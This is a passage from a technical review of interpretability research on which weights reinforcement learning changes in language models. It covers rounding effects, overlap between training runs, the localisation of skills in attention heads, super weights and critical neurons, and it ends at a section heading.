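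Training on mathematics and training on code change weights in many of the same places, and those places depend mainly on the starting model. If each skill had its own rows and columns, the two kinds of training should change different weights.

### The share of weights that change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. The training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly all layers and matrices, but hardly changed the normalisation factors.

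How many weights change seems to depend more on the source of the training text than on the training method. When a model learned from its own correct answers by ordinary supervised training, about 90% of its weights stayed the same. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, left about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. Penalising the model for drifting from its original outputs, together with related limits, made little difference (69.8% of weights unchanged with these measures, 68.8% without).

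Mukherjee and colleagues then trained two models again from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Test scores were as good as before or better, and 94.0% and 90.5% of the weights ended at the same values as in full training. But these percentages include the frozen weights, which match because neither run changed them. If the frozen weights made up about 80% of each model, as in similar published models, then only 50% to 70% of the weights that could change ended at the same value.

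### The rank of the changes

The matrices of weight changes had, on average, over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changes few weights but, unlike LoRA, doesn't limit the changes to a few directions. High rank is weak evidence for this, because scattered changes almost always produce it. Randomly changing just 0.3% of the weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would nearly always produce a matrix of changes with full rank.

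Any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts whose sizes are its singular values, and rank also counts the tiny parts the same as the large ones. In a follow-up, *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) counted only the largest singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values. This "effective rank" was about 88% of the maximum in two Qwen3 models with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and about 25% with plain gradient descent, which takes steps proportional to the gradient.

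*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) describes how each weight matrix changes during training with a single direction. In most matrices, progress along that direction was close to a straight line over time (R² above 0.98), regular enough to extrapolate the rest of training. An update can have one dominant direction and still have nearly full rank if the remaining changes are small and irregular. Rounding could produce such changes even if the underlying update had rank one.

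### A test for 16-bit weights

The share of unchanged weights depends on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed tolerance doesn't suit bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that most of these models use. The format keeps about the same relative precision at every size, so small numbers lie much closer together than large ones. For example, a tolerance of 0.00001 treats 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, though they are more than 100 representable steps apart.

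Zhu and colleagues count a weight w as unchanged if its new value w′ satisfies

|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|)

Two different bfloat16 numbers always differ by more than 1/256 of the larger one, or about 0.4%. Only identical numbers can therefore pass the test. The table shows some of the results:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
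| The resulting model | Reinforcement learning, mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, code | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long reinforcement learning, mixed tasks | 36.3% |
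| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 91.7% |

Across all the models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. Reinforcement learning does not always change only a small minority of the weights, though, since long training on mixed tasks changed nearly two-thirds of them.

The old tolerance explains part of the gap between the two studies. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the mathematics model listed at 53.8% in the table and found 77.4% of its weights unchanged. The appendix to the first study by Mukherjee and colleagues lists results for a tolerance of 0.00000001. At that tolerance, the unchanged share falls from 96% to 72% for one preference-trained model and ranges from 50% to 88% across the twelve models listed.

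### Changes too small to register

Much of the remaining sparsity comes from rounding. During training, the computer usually keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight and adds the updates to it, but the model computes with a 16-bit version. Updates have no effect on the model until they have moved the 32-bit copy far enough to round to a different 16-bit number.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) estimate that a weight w must move by roughly |w|/256 before its stored value changes. They used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is about how far Adam typically moves a weight per step. A weight of 0.02 has to move about 0.00008, which takes 26 steps in the same direction, while a weight of 0.0005 can change in a single step.

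They measured this in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the gradients were non-zero at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same. So training computed an update for almost every weight. Mukherjee and colleagues had thought in their first study that about 70% of the weights in one model remained untouched throughout training. In *Do We Need Adam?*, they accept that rounding is part of the reason the weights didn't change.

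Two further tests support the rounding explanation. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates would cross the threshold, and most of the sparsity disappeared. The sparsity also disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. Zhu and colleagues credit this result to Shenfeld and colleagues, as do Miahi and Belilovsky.

Rounding also affects supervised fine-tuning, but supervised updates are usually larger and more consistent than those in reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning typically uses lower learning rates because large updates make it unstable. *Do We Need Adam?* compares the gradient at one step with the running average of earlier gradients. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.997 in supervised training and −0.007 in reinforcement learning.

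Roughly speaking, a weight that moves by 0.000001 in the same direction at each of 1,000 steps travels 0.001. If each step goes up or down at random, the typical distance is √1,000 × 0.000001, or about 0.00003. This smaller distance is enough to change a 16-bit weight of 0.005 but not one of 0.02. Reinforcement learning would therefore change mostly small weights even if its updates were the same size for every weight.

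The optimiser also affects the share of weights that change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, AdamW changed about 9% of the weights in Qwen3-8B and plain gradient descent about 0.01%, with similar average scores on six mathematics and science tests (69.5 and 70.0). The old fixed tolerance probably misses some of the changes in both cases. Still, two training runs with similar scores can differ several hundredfold in how many weights they change, so the share is weak evidence of how much of the model a skill occupies.

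Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. The 32-bit copies accumulate small updates, so a weight will show a change if its updates push in the same direction for long enough. They infer that training has a persistent bias towards certain places in the matrices. The obvious test is to check whether separate training runs change the same weights.

### Five runs from one model

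Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. One had trained on mathematics, two on code and two on a mixture that included both. For each pair of versions, they took the sets of changed weights, A and B, and computed the Jaccard overlap:

J = (number of weights in both A and B) / (number of weights in A or B)

The overlap is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two runs change shares p and q of a matrix independently, the expected overlap is

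pq / (p + q − pq)

In the query matrix of layer 13, the average overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The results for that layer's other matrices were similar, from 0.55 in the attention output matrix (chance 0.37) to 0.60 in the value matrix (chance 0.47).

A chance overlap of 0.43 means that each run changed about 60% of the query matrix. An overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in another, which is moderately more than the 60% expected by chance.

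Differences in weight size could produce an excess this large. All five runs started with the same weights, so the same small weights changed most easily in each. Suppose half the weights are small and change in 90% of runs, and the other half are large and change in 30%. Each run then changes 60% of the weights. On average, two runs both change (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 45% of the weights, and at least one of the two changes 75%. The overlap is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, even though the runs share only their starting weights.

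The first study by Mukherjee and colleagues suggests that the task has little influence on which weights change. Two preference-training runs that differed only in random seed shared 60% of their changed weights, or 1.6 times the chance level. The overlap was 1.8 times chance when the researchers switched from general preference data to answers to mathematics problems, and 2.6 times chance when they changed the seed, the data and the training method together. These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because smaller sets can exceed chance by more. But if each task had its own weights, the overlap should have fallen towards chance when the data changed.

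### Stripes along head dimensions

Zhu and colleagues mapped the changes by colouring each weight according to the share of the five runs that had changed it. The maps had horizontal stripes in the query, key and value matrices and vertical stripes in the attention output matrix. In the y = Wx convention, these rows and columns both correspond to head dimensions. Similar stripes appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

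They also measured the share of changed weights in each row and column during a single run. The row shares in the query matrix peaked in the same places after 240, 720 and 1,200 steps, while their overall level rose. The column shares in the output matrix did the same. Some peaks separated whole heads and others lay within a head. The shares had no clear pattern across the query matrix's columns or the output matrix's rows, which correspond to residual-stream dimensions.

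These stripes therefore run in a different direction from the outlier stripes that gradient-based scores produce in the query matrix. Adam may explain the difference, because its rescaling largely cancels the effect of large inputs. Whether a weight changes then depends on how consistently it moves in one direction and how far it has to move for the change to register.

The second factor alone would produce stripes wherever some rows have smaller weights than others, as the fast rotary rows probably do. A map of the changes in weights stored at 32 bits would show whether any stripes remain without the effect of rounding, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

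### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates". The first limits how much the model's behaviour can change at each step. Because the model learns from its own answers, an update shifts probability among answers it might already have given. The KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, therefore stays below a small limit K. For small changes Δ in the weights, this means approximately

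½ · ΔᵀFΔ ≤ K

where F is the Fisher matrix. A weight with a high diagonal Fisher score can therefore move less within the same limit.

The second gate is the structure of the pre-trained matrices. Zhu and colleagues call the directions with the largest singular values principal directions. They expect changes along these directions to affect the output sharply, and so expect small updates to fall along other directions. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

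The first gate has good support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks with reinforcement learning and with supervised training. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the original model, and it preserved old abilities better. The divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, while the number of changed weights and the rank of the changes didn't consistently do so. In a small image-recognition experiment, supervised training on answers chosen to minimise the divergence preserved old abilities even better than reinforcement learning. So old abilities seem to survive because the outputs stay close to the original model's, rather than because few weights change.

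The argument for the second gate has a gap. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small enough change to the weights can't rotate the principal directions far or alter their singular values much. But that holds for any small change, including one from supervised training, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning avoids those directions.

The measured differences may therefore partly reflect the size of the changes. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of three training methods on Qwen3-8B. Supervised training rotated the principal directions of a representative layer by more than 10°, and reinforcement learning rotated them by less than 0.5°. Distillation in which the model learns from a teacher's judgements of the model's own answers rotated them by about 1°, and the share of weights it changed was also between the shares for the other two methods.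 This supports the idea that a model's weights change less when it learns from its own answers, whatever the training signal.

### Principal weights and small weights

To find out which individual weights change, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from only its largest singular values and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights, and more of the smallest weights in the original matrix, than chance would predict. Most of the principal weights that changed were small in the original matrix.

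In the distillation study, reinforcement learning changed 27.8% of Qwen3-8B's weights, and 73.5% of those changes were in the low-magnitude group. If that group contains the smallest 30% of weights, as the figures for supervised training suggest, then reinforcement learning changed about 68% of the small weights but only about 11% of the rest.

The weights that move are thus largely not the dominant ones. Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that training avoids principal directions, but rounding would have the same effect, because principal weights tend to be large. Their freezing experiment is a more direct test, since it measures what the model can learn when only certain weights can change. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics and averaged its scores on four tests:

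| Weights free to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights worked worst, and training the small ones worked better than training a larger random set. But the differences are only one to three points, and Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds. Rounding could also contribute to the differences, because small updates to a large weight don't change the rounded value the model uses until they add up. In a related test, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates.

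A weight that doesn't change during training can still be essential. The starting model can already solve some of the problems, and training may only make small adjustments around the weights that model relies on. There is therefore no reason to expect the weights that change to be the same ones whose removal harms performance.

### Rotating the weights

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the locations depend on what a layer computes or on how its weights are arranged. They rewrote the weights of two layers in Qwen3-4B without changing the function the model computed, then trained it.

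The method uses a freedom in the value and output matrices. Let V be one head's value matrix and O its part of the output matrix. Between the two, attention only averages the value vectors. Now take any rotation R of the head's dimensions and replace V with RV and O with ORᵀ. Rotating every value vector rotates their average in the same way. Since RᵀR leaves every vector unchanged,

(ORᵀ)(RV) = OV

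and the head's output stays the same. But each row of the new value matrix is a mixture of all the old rows in that head, and each column of the new output matrix is a mixture of the old columns.

Researchers rotated the value and output matrices in layers 20 and 25. In layer 20 they also reordered the heads, moving the matching parts of all four attention matrices together. They then compared the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in all the others. In a second ordinary run, it stayed high throughout the model.

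This is strong evidence that the locations don't follow from the task or from what the layer computes, because both stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the pre-trained weights causes the bias. But reordering the heads would lower the overlap even if training changed exactly the same heads, because their weights are now in different positions. Restoring the original order before comparing would have removed this effect.

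The rotation also changes which weights are small. Suppose a head has two dimensions, and the weights from one input are 0.1 and 0.001. A 45° rotation turns them into about 0.070 and 0.071. An update of 0.00001 would have changed the stored weight of 0.001, but an update to either new weight must be about 0.0003 to survive rounding. The result therefore fits the rounding explanation as well as the geometric one.

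On either explanation, reading meaning into a single row of a value matrix or column of an output matrix is risky. The rotated model has the same abilities as the original, but its row 5 is a mixture of the old rows, so a finding that row 5 held arithmetic would no longer be true after the rotation.

Other rows and columns have more fixed meanings. Rotary position embedding ties query and key rows to particular frequencies, so rotating them arbitrarily would change the model's answers. The nonlinear function in the feed-forward block also prevents neurons from mixing freely, although they can be reordered. An attention head remains a distinct unit when the dimensions within it are rotated. A more stable description of the value and output matrices would need coordinates that don't depend on how the head dimensions are numbered.

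### Same places, different directions

Two training runs can change the same weights in different directions. Wu, Li and colleagues studied this through model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models in the hope of combining their skills. They compared two 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. The two models' changes in each layer were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero.

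However, the two runs changed the same weights more often than chance would predict. One run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other 23.3%, so about 3.3% would have changed in both by chance, but 11.5% did. About half of these shared weights moved in opposite directions, as expected if the directions were unrelated. In this pair, the starting model seems to have influenced which weights changed but not the direction in which they moved.

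A mathematics model and a coding model, each with 1.5 billion parameters, were more alike. 18.5% of the weights had changed in both models, compared with 6.7% expected by chance, and about nine-tenths of these had moved in the same direction. This is hard to reconcile with the general claim that reinforcement learning runs take unrelated directions. It is also the opposite of what we would expect if mathematics and code occupied separate weights.

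Merging the reinforcement-learning models usually harmed them. The two 7-billion-parameter models had a mean score of 76.3% on the MATH problems, but the model made by simply averaging their weights scored 63.0%, below the starting model's 71.5%. Wu, Li and colleagues contrast this with two supervised models whose merged version scored 71.9%, compared with their mean of 58.5%. But one of those two had already scored 71.5%, so the merged model mostly improved on the weaker one. A smaller supervised pair got worse on MATH with every merging method the researchers tried.

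The paper's own method did better. Where two updates conflict, it keeps the one whose weight has the higher Fisher score. The merged model scored 70.8% on MATH, compared with 63.5% without this step. The Fisher score is therefore useful for choosing between updates, though the merged model still scored slightly below the starting model.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) also found nearly orthogonal changes, here between tasks, but counts them as an advantage. It reports that supervised training produced more similar changes across tasks, some in opposite directions, and attributes forgetting to this interference. In a space of several billion dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so a cosine near zero isn't evidence of special structure. The cosine also isn't enough to tell whether two updates will work together, because that depends on how they affect the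 model's outputs.

The order of training also affects comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised training. *GRRR* (2026) finds that when reinforcement learning follows supervised training, its changes to the weights are nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones. The changes are substantially more aligned when the two methods start separately from the same model. Part of the difference may therefore arise because the supervised stage has already made the changes that both methods would make.

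### Uneven effects across layers

Layers can contribute unequally to the new skill even when the changes are spread evenly. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) divided the layers of models that handle both images and text into early, middle and late thirds. Freezing the middle or late layers during reinforcement learning removed most of the improvement, while freezing the early layers had a much weaker effect. Moving the trained middle and late layers into a model that had received only supervised training improved its reasoning.

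These experiments test whether the changes matter, which can't be determined by counting the changed weights. However, they concern blocks of many layers in vision-language models, so they don't locate a skill in particular rows or columns.

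## Attention heads, neurons and single weights

A capability could depend on parts of a model that are larger or smaller than a row of weights. Researchers have switched off whole attention heads, single neurons and even single weights to see which capabilities the model loses. Removing a few heads can severely impair one skill and leave most others intact, but removing a few critical neurons or weights usually destroys all of the model's capabilities at once.

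### Heads as bands of weights

An attention head's weights occupy a block of adjacent rows in the query, key and value matrices and a block of adjacent columns in the attention output matrix. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 heads per layer with 128 dimensions each. Counting from zero, head 21 gets its queries from rows 2,688 to 2,815 of the query matrix, and the columns with the same numbers in the output matrix carry its results to the residual stream. In this model, each group of four heads shares keys and values, so heads 20 to 23 all use rows 640 to 767 of the key and value matrices.

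Switching off a head sets its 128 outputs to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing its 128 columns in the output matrix, or about 524,000 weights. If a capability depended only on a few heads, a map of its important weights would show bands 128 wide. Dettmers and colleagues found such bands in LLaMA-65B, and the head dimensions that Zhang and colleagues found critical in LLaMA-2 lay mostly in a few heads. Rows and columns that stand out may therefore be parts of heads, and a heat map alone can't show whether the row or the head is the better unit.

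### Finding heads with random knockouts

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues looked for the heads behind mathematics, programming, rhyming and swearing. They switched off many heads at a time, so they needed only 100 or 200 tests of the model to find five heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. The obvious method would take 5,120 tests, because it switches off each head in turn, leaves off the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats.

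For mathematics, they ran this model 100 times on 100 problems from GSM8K. Each run switched off a random 2% of the heads, about 20 of them, and every head was off in roughly the same number of runs. They then described the accuracy yᵢ in run i as

yᵢ = b + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ + error

where b is the accuracy with all heads on, xⱼ is the effect of switching off head j, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was off in run i and 0 if it was on. A hundred runs can't determine 1,024 effects by ordinary regression, since many different combinations would fit equally well. The researchers therefore used the Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty for the total size of the effects. With M runs, it minimises

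(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The heads with the most negative effects are the ones the task seems to need.

To see why the penalty helps, suppose a model has six heads, A to F, and scores 80 with all of them on.

| Run | Heads switched off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 50 |
| 2 | A, D, E | 80 |
| 3 | B, D, F | 80 |
| 4 | C, E, F | 50 |

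All four scores are consistent with head C being the only one that matters, with its removal lowering the score by 30 points. They are also consistent with removing A and removing F each lowering the score by 30 points and removing D raising it by 30. The sizes of the effects add up to 30 points in the first explanation and 90 in the second, so the penalty favours the first.

The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects add up. In theory, the number of runs it needs then grows roughly with k log(N/k), where k is the number of heads that matter and N is the total. The method finds heads that matter individually, but it can miss pairs whose effects don't add up. If two heads can replace each other, performance drops only when both are off. With 2% of heads off at random, a given pair is off together in about one run in 2,500, so 100 runs would almost certainly miss it.

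### The effect of removing five heads

Bair and colleagues tested three Llama and three Qwen models, all trained to follow instructions. The table shows their scores in per cent before and after removing the five heads selected for each task. MBPP is a set of short programming problems. The swearing score is the number of swear words the model produced, relative to the number the intact model produced. The last column shows the largest fall in the average score on four general exams in any of the four experiments.

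| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) | Rhyming | Swearing | General exams, largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 65.5 → 47.2 | 100 → 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 67.3 → 47.2 | 100 → 64.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 41.6 → 8.9 | 100 → 27.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 56.6 → 26.5 | 100 → 67.4 | 2.6 |
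| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 38.9 → 11.2 | 100 → 38.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 29.2 → 11.8 | 100 → 78.2 | 1.8 |

The largest drop in mathematics scores was about 60 points, in Qwen 2.5 7B, whose score on the general exams fell by only 1 point in the same experiment. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6 points on average and no other score by more than 3. Some individual scores fell by more than the averages, however. For example, removing Qwen 2.5 7B's programming heads lowered its HellaSwag score from 80.4% to 71.3%.

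The results vary a lot between skills. The Qwen models lost nearly all their programming ability, but the Llama models lost only about a fifth of their programming score. The swearing results are the least reliable, because the test had only 12 prompts and the scores varied widely between repeated searches. A model that refused to list swear words would also score the same as one that could no longer produce them.

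The general exams are multiple choice, as in the mathematics study by Christ and colleagues, but here the researchers also tested short sums that don't need a written solution. Removing the GSM8K heads cut the score on these sums from 85.3% to 25.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.3% to 14.7% in Llama 3.2 3B, so the heads in both models matter for arithmetic and not just for writing long answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the score barely changed (51.7% to 49.7%), so its GSM8K heads may do something else.

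Replacing the mathematics heads' outputs with their averages did nearly as much damage as replacing them with zeros. In Llama 3.1 8B, the GSM8K score fell by 36 points with averages and 41 with zeros. These heads must therefore supply something that changes with the problem, unlike LLaMA-2's massive activations, which Sun and colleagues could replace with their averages without any harm.

Larger models lose more points, which Bair and colleagues take as evidence that they localise skills more strongly, but larger models also start with higher scores. On GSM8K, the three Llama models lost 52%, 62% and 69% of their original scores, with the smallest model losing the most. Five heads also make up a larger share of the smallest Llama's heads (1%) than of the largest one's (0.5%). The Qwen models show no steady trend with size.

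The search isn't very precise. With 100 runs, it found on average only one of the two heads that did the most damage when removed individually. Those two heads, in layers 15 and 16, alone account for a 35-point fall, which means much of the effect comes from fewer than five heads.

### Tasks that did not separate

Bair and colleagues also tried WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top five heads for each subject lowered the scores by only 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points. None of the methods they tried found heads whose removal lowered the scores much more. Either the knowledge is spread over many heads or it depends mainly on the feed-forward blocks, which this method doesn't test.

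In the two smaller Llama models, a single head did reduce WMDP scores to chance, but it also affected all three subjects and MMLU. The researchers conclude that small models may have heads for a type of question rather than for a subject.

The method also returned some heads that damaged performance on many tasks when switched off. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the lists of task-specific heads, which partly explains why the losses on the general exams were small. Switching off one universal head in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score from 78.5% to 1.2%, its programming score to zero and its MMLU score to below chance. The model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and it answered every MBPP problem with the same function for checking prime numbers. "Universal" is slightly too strong, because switching off the same head had almost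 no effect on swearing or rhyming.

Another universal head in this model puts nearly all its attention on the start marker, and Bair and colleagues suspect that it helps form attention sinks. The same search can therefore find both heads used for arithmetic and heads that the whole model needs to function.

### Super weights

The smallest known set whose removal wrecks a language model consists of one weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found it in LLaMA-7B's feed-forward down matrix in layer 2, at row 3,968 and column 7,003. They compared removing it with removing the 7,000 largest other weights:

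| | Intact | Super weight removed | 7,000 others removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 |
| Perplexity on C4 web text | 7.08 | 764 | 7.57 |
| Average accuracy on seven tests | 70.1% | 35.1% | 69.2% |

The super weight is important because of its position rather than its size, since some of the 7,000 weights were larger. It connects an unusually active neuron, 7,003, to residual-stream dimension 3,968. The product of the neuron's value and the weight dominates the down matrix's output in that dimension and produces a massive activation. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight, the activation shrank by 75%.

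The researchers find super weights quickly by running the model on a single prompt and looking for a layer where both an input and an output of the down matrix spike. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. They then remove the weight and repeat the search until the largest activations are much smaller. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

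Even these few weights share rows. All four super weights in OLMo 7B are in row 269, across different layers. Phi-3-mini's six are split between two layers, where they occupy the same three rows and a single column per layer. The rows match because the layers write to the same outlier dimensions. In LLaMA-2, the super weights are in row 2,533 of the 7B model and row 4,743 of the 13B model, both of which Sun and colleagues had identified as massive-activation dimensions. The single normalisation weight that made the 13B model collapse acts on that model's other massive-activation dimension, 2,100.

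*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) found a similar pattern in the weights that the compression method HASSLE-free keeps. The columns containing these weights closely matched those of known outliers and super weights. But approximating the matrix from its largest singular values required a rank of at least 1,500 to restore the super weight, and nearly full rank to restore all the weights HASSLE-free had kept. The result was similar in a layer without a super weight. This is further evidence against Wang and colleagues' idea that important rows and columns imply a low-rank structure.

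The massive activation explains only part of the damage. After Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, restoring the activation raised average accuracy from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which suggests a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%.

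Without the super weight, the model is more likely to produce common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Apple's summary of the study, *The Super Weight*, takes this to mean that super weights help determine which meaningful words the model writes. But Wang and Bagci found that damaged models in general drift towards common answers, so the change may be just a symptom of the damage.

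Yu and colleagues also found that enlarging super weights, which every task depends on, slightly improved average accuracy in several models. This weakens the argument from amplification in Christ and colleagues' mathematics study, because a gain in mathematics could come from enlarging weights that aren't specific to mathematics.

### Replicating and training super weights

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the known super weights from five models, and all five collapsed. Removing one weight from Mistral 7B made its perplexity too large to compute. Removing two from OLMo 1B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13 to about 48,000.

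Subramanian and colleagues then removed the two largest weights from each of five other models, which had no effect. They concluded that the phenomenon doesn't apply to all language models. However, Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing thousands of the largest weights does little harm. To show that the five models have no super weights, Subramanian and colleagues would have needed to search for activation spikes. Qin and colleagues made two of the five, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, collapse by silencing four neurons.

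In OLMo 1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 Wikipedia samples tested. Like the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found, these positions don't depend on the text.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried to teach OLMo 1B to answer a set of school science questions by training only its "super weights". They trained 4,096 weights, but OLMo 1B has just two known super weights, so most of the 4,096 must have been other weights, chosen for their size. The model's score fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the same as guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 random weights in the down matrices, the score rose from 60.7% to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once. The experiment shows that large weights can be a poor place to add an ability, because moderate changes to them disrupt what the model already does.

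Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts, have similar weak points. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to these models. *Language models are getting harder to kill* offers a hypothesis for why single weights could matter more in them. If experts specialise, the model may not store the same knowledge in several places, so one expert, or one weight in it, could become critical. This hypothesis would be expensive to test.

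### Critical neurons

Qin and colleagues made 21 models collapse by silencing a few neurons. To find those neurons, they added random noise to each model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by the average change in their values. They then silenced neurons from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

Disabling seven neurons was enough to break Llama 3.3 70B, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text to 3.9 million from 5.4. Gemma 7B broke after three neurons were disabled, and its perplexity rose from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by DeepSeek was less fragile. It took 28 neurons, and its perplexity reached only about 800.

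The ranking favours neurons with large values because it uses the absolute change rather than the change relative to a neuron's usual value. If a critical neuron is an output of a down matrix, silencing it removes a whole row of weights, including any super weight in that row. The two studies may therefore have found much the same weak points.

The collapse is sudden. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained by DeepSeek for the capital of France. It gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical neuron silenced, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with all three. These effects don't add together as the regression for heads assumes, so a method that estimates each neuron's effect separately could miss a set like this.

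Qin and colleagues report in their conference slides that, in further tests, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on all seven exams, which covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions. Random guessing would have scored above zero on two of the exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple choice, so the models must have stopped giving usable answers.

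### Weights times gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, made models collapse with a score that needs no search for spikes. For a weight w with gradient g, it is

WAG = −g·w

The absolute value of this quantity is the first-order score used in many of the capability studies. Datta and colleagues show that it also measures the effect of changing a weight by a percentage. If w becomes w(1 + ε), the loss changes by about ε·g·w, so the loss is more sensitive to scaling a weight with a large score.

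Researchers removed weights from Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 12B and had the models write out answers to programming, mathematics and common-sense problems. The Llama model's scores fell to nearly zero on most tests after they removed about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did much less harm. With 8,000 weights removed, Qwen3 4B answered a problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name. It still solved the problem when the 8,000 weights were chosen by size or gradient alone.

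Removing the weights with the highest WAG scores made the models collapse, and so did removing those with the most negative scores. The second result is odd because the score is also the first-order estimate of how much the loss rises when a weight is set to zero, so removing weights with the most negative scores should have lowered the loss. The score finds weights with large effects but doesn't reliably predict whether removing them raises or lowers the loss.

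Most of the selected weights were in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early ones. In Gemma 3 12B, up to 6,665 of about 24,000 selected weights came from a single late layer. Models therefore seem to have more than one kind of weak point, and not all of them depend on a massive activation in an early layer.

Even Wu and colleagues' smallest theory-of-mind masks, at 2 weights per million, were four times the share that nearly wiped out Llama 3.2 3B's scores in this study. A mask's small size is therefore not evidence that its weights serve a single skill.

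### Language-selective units

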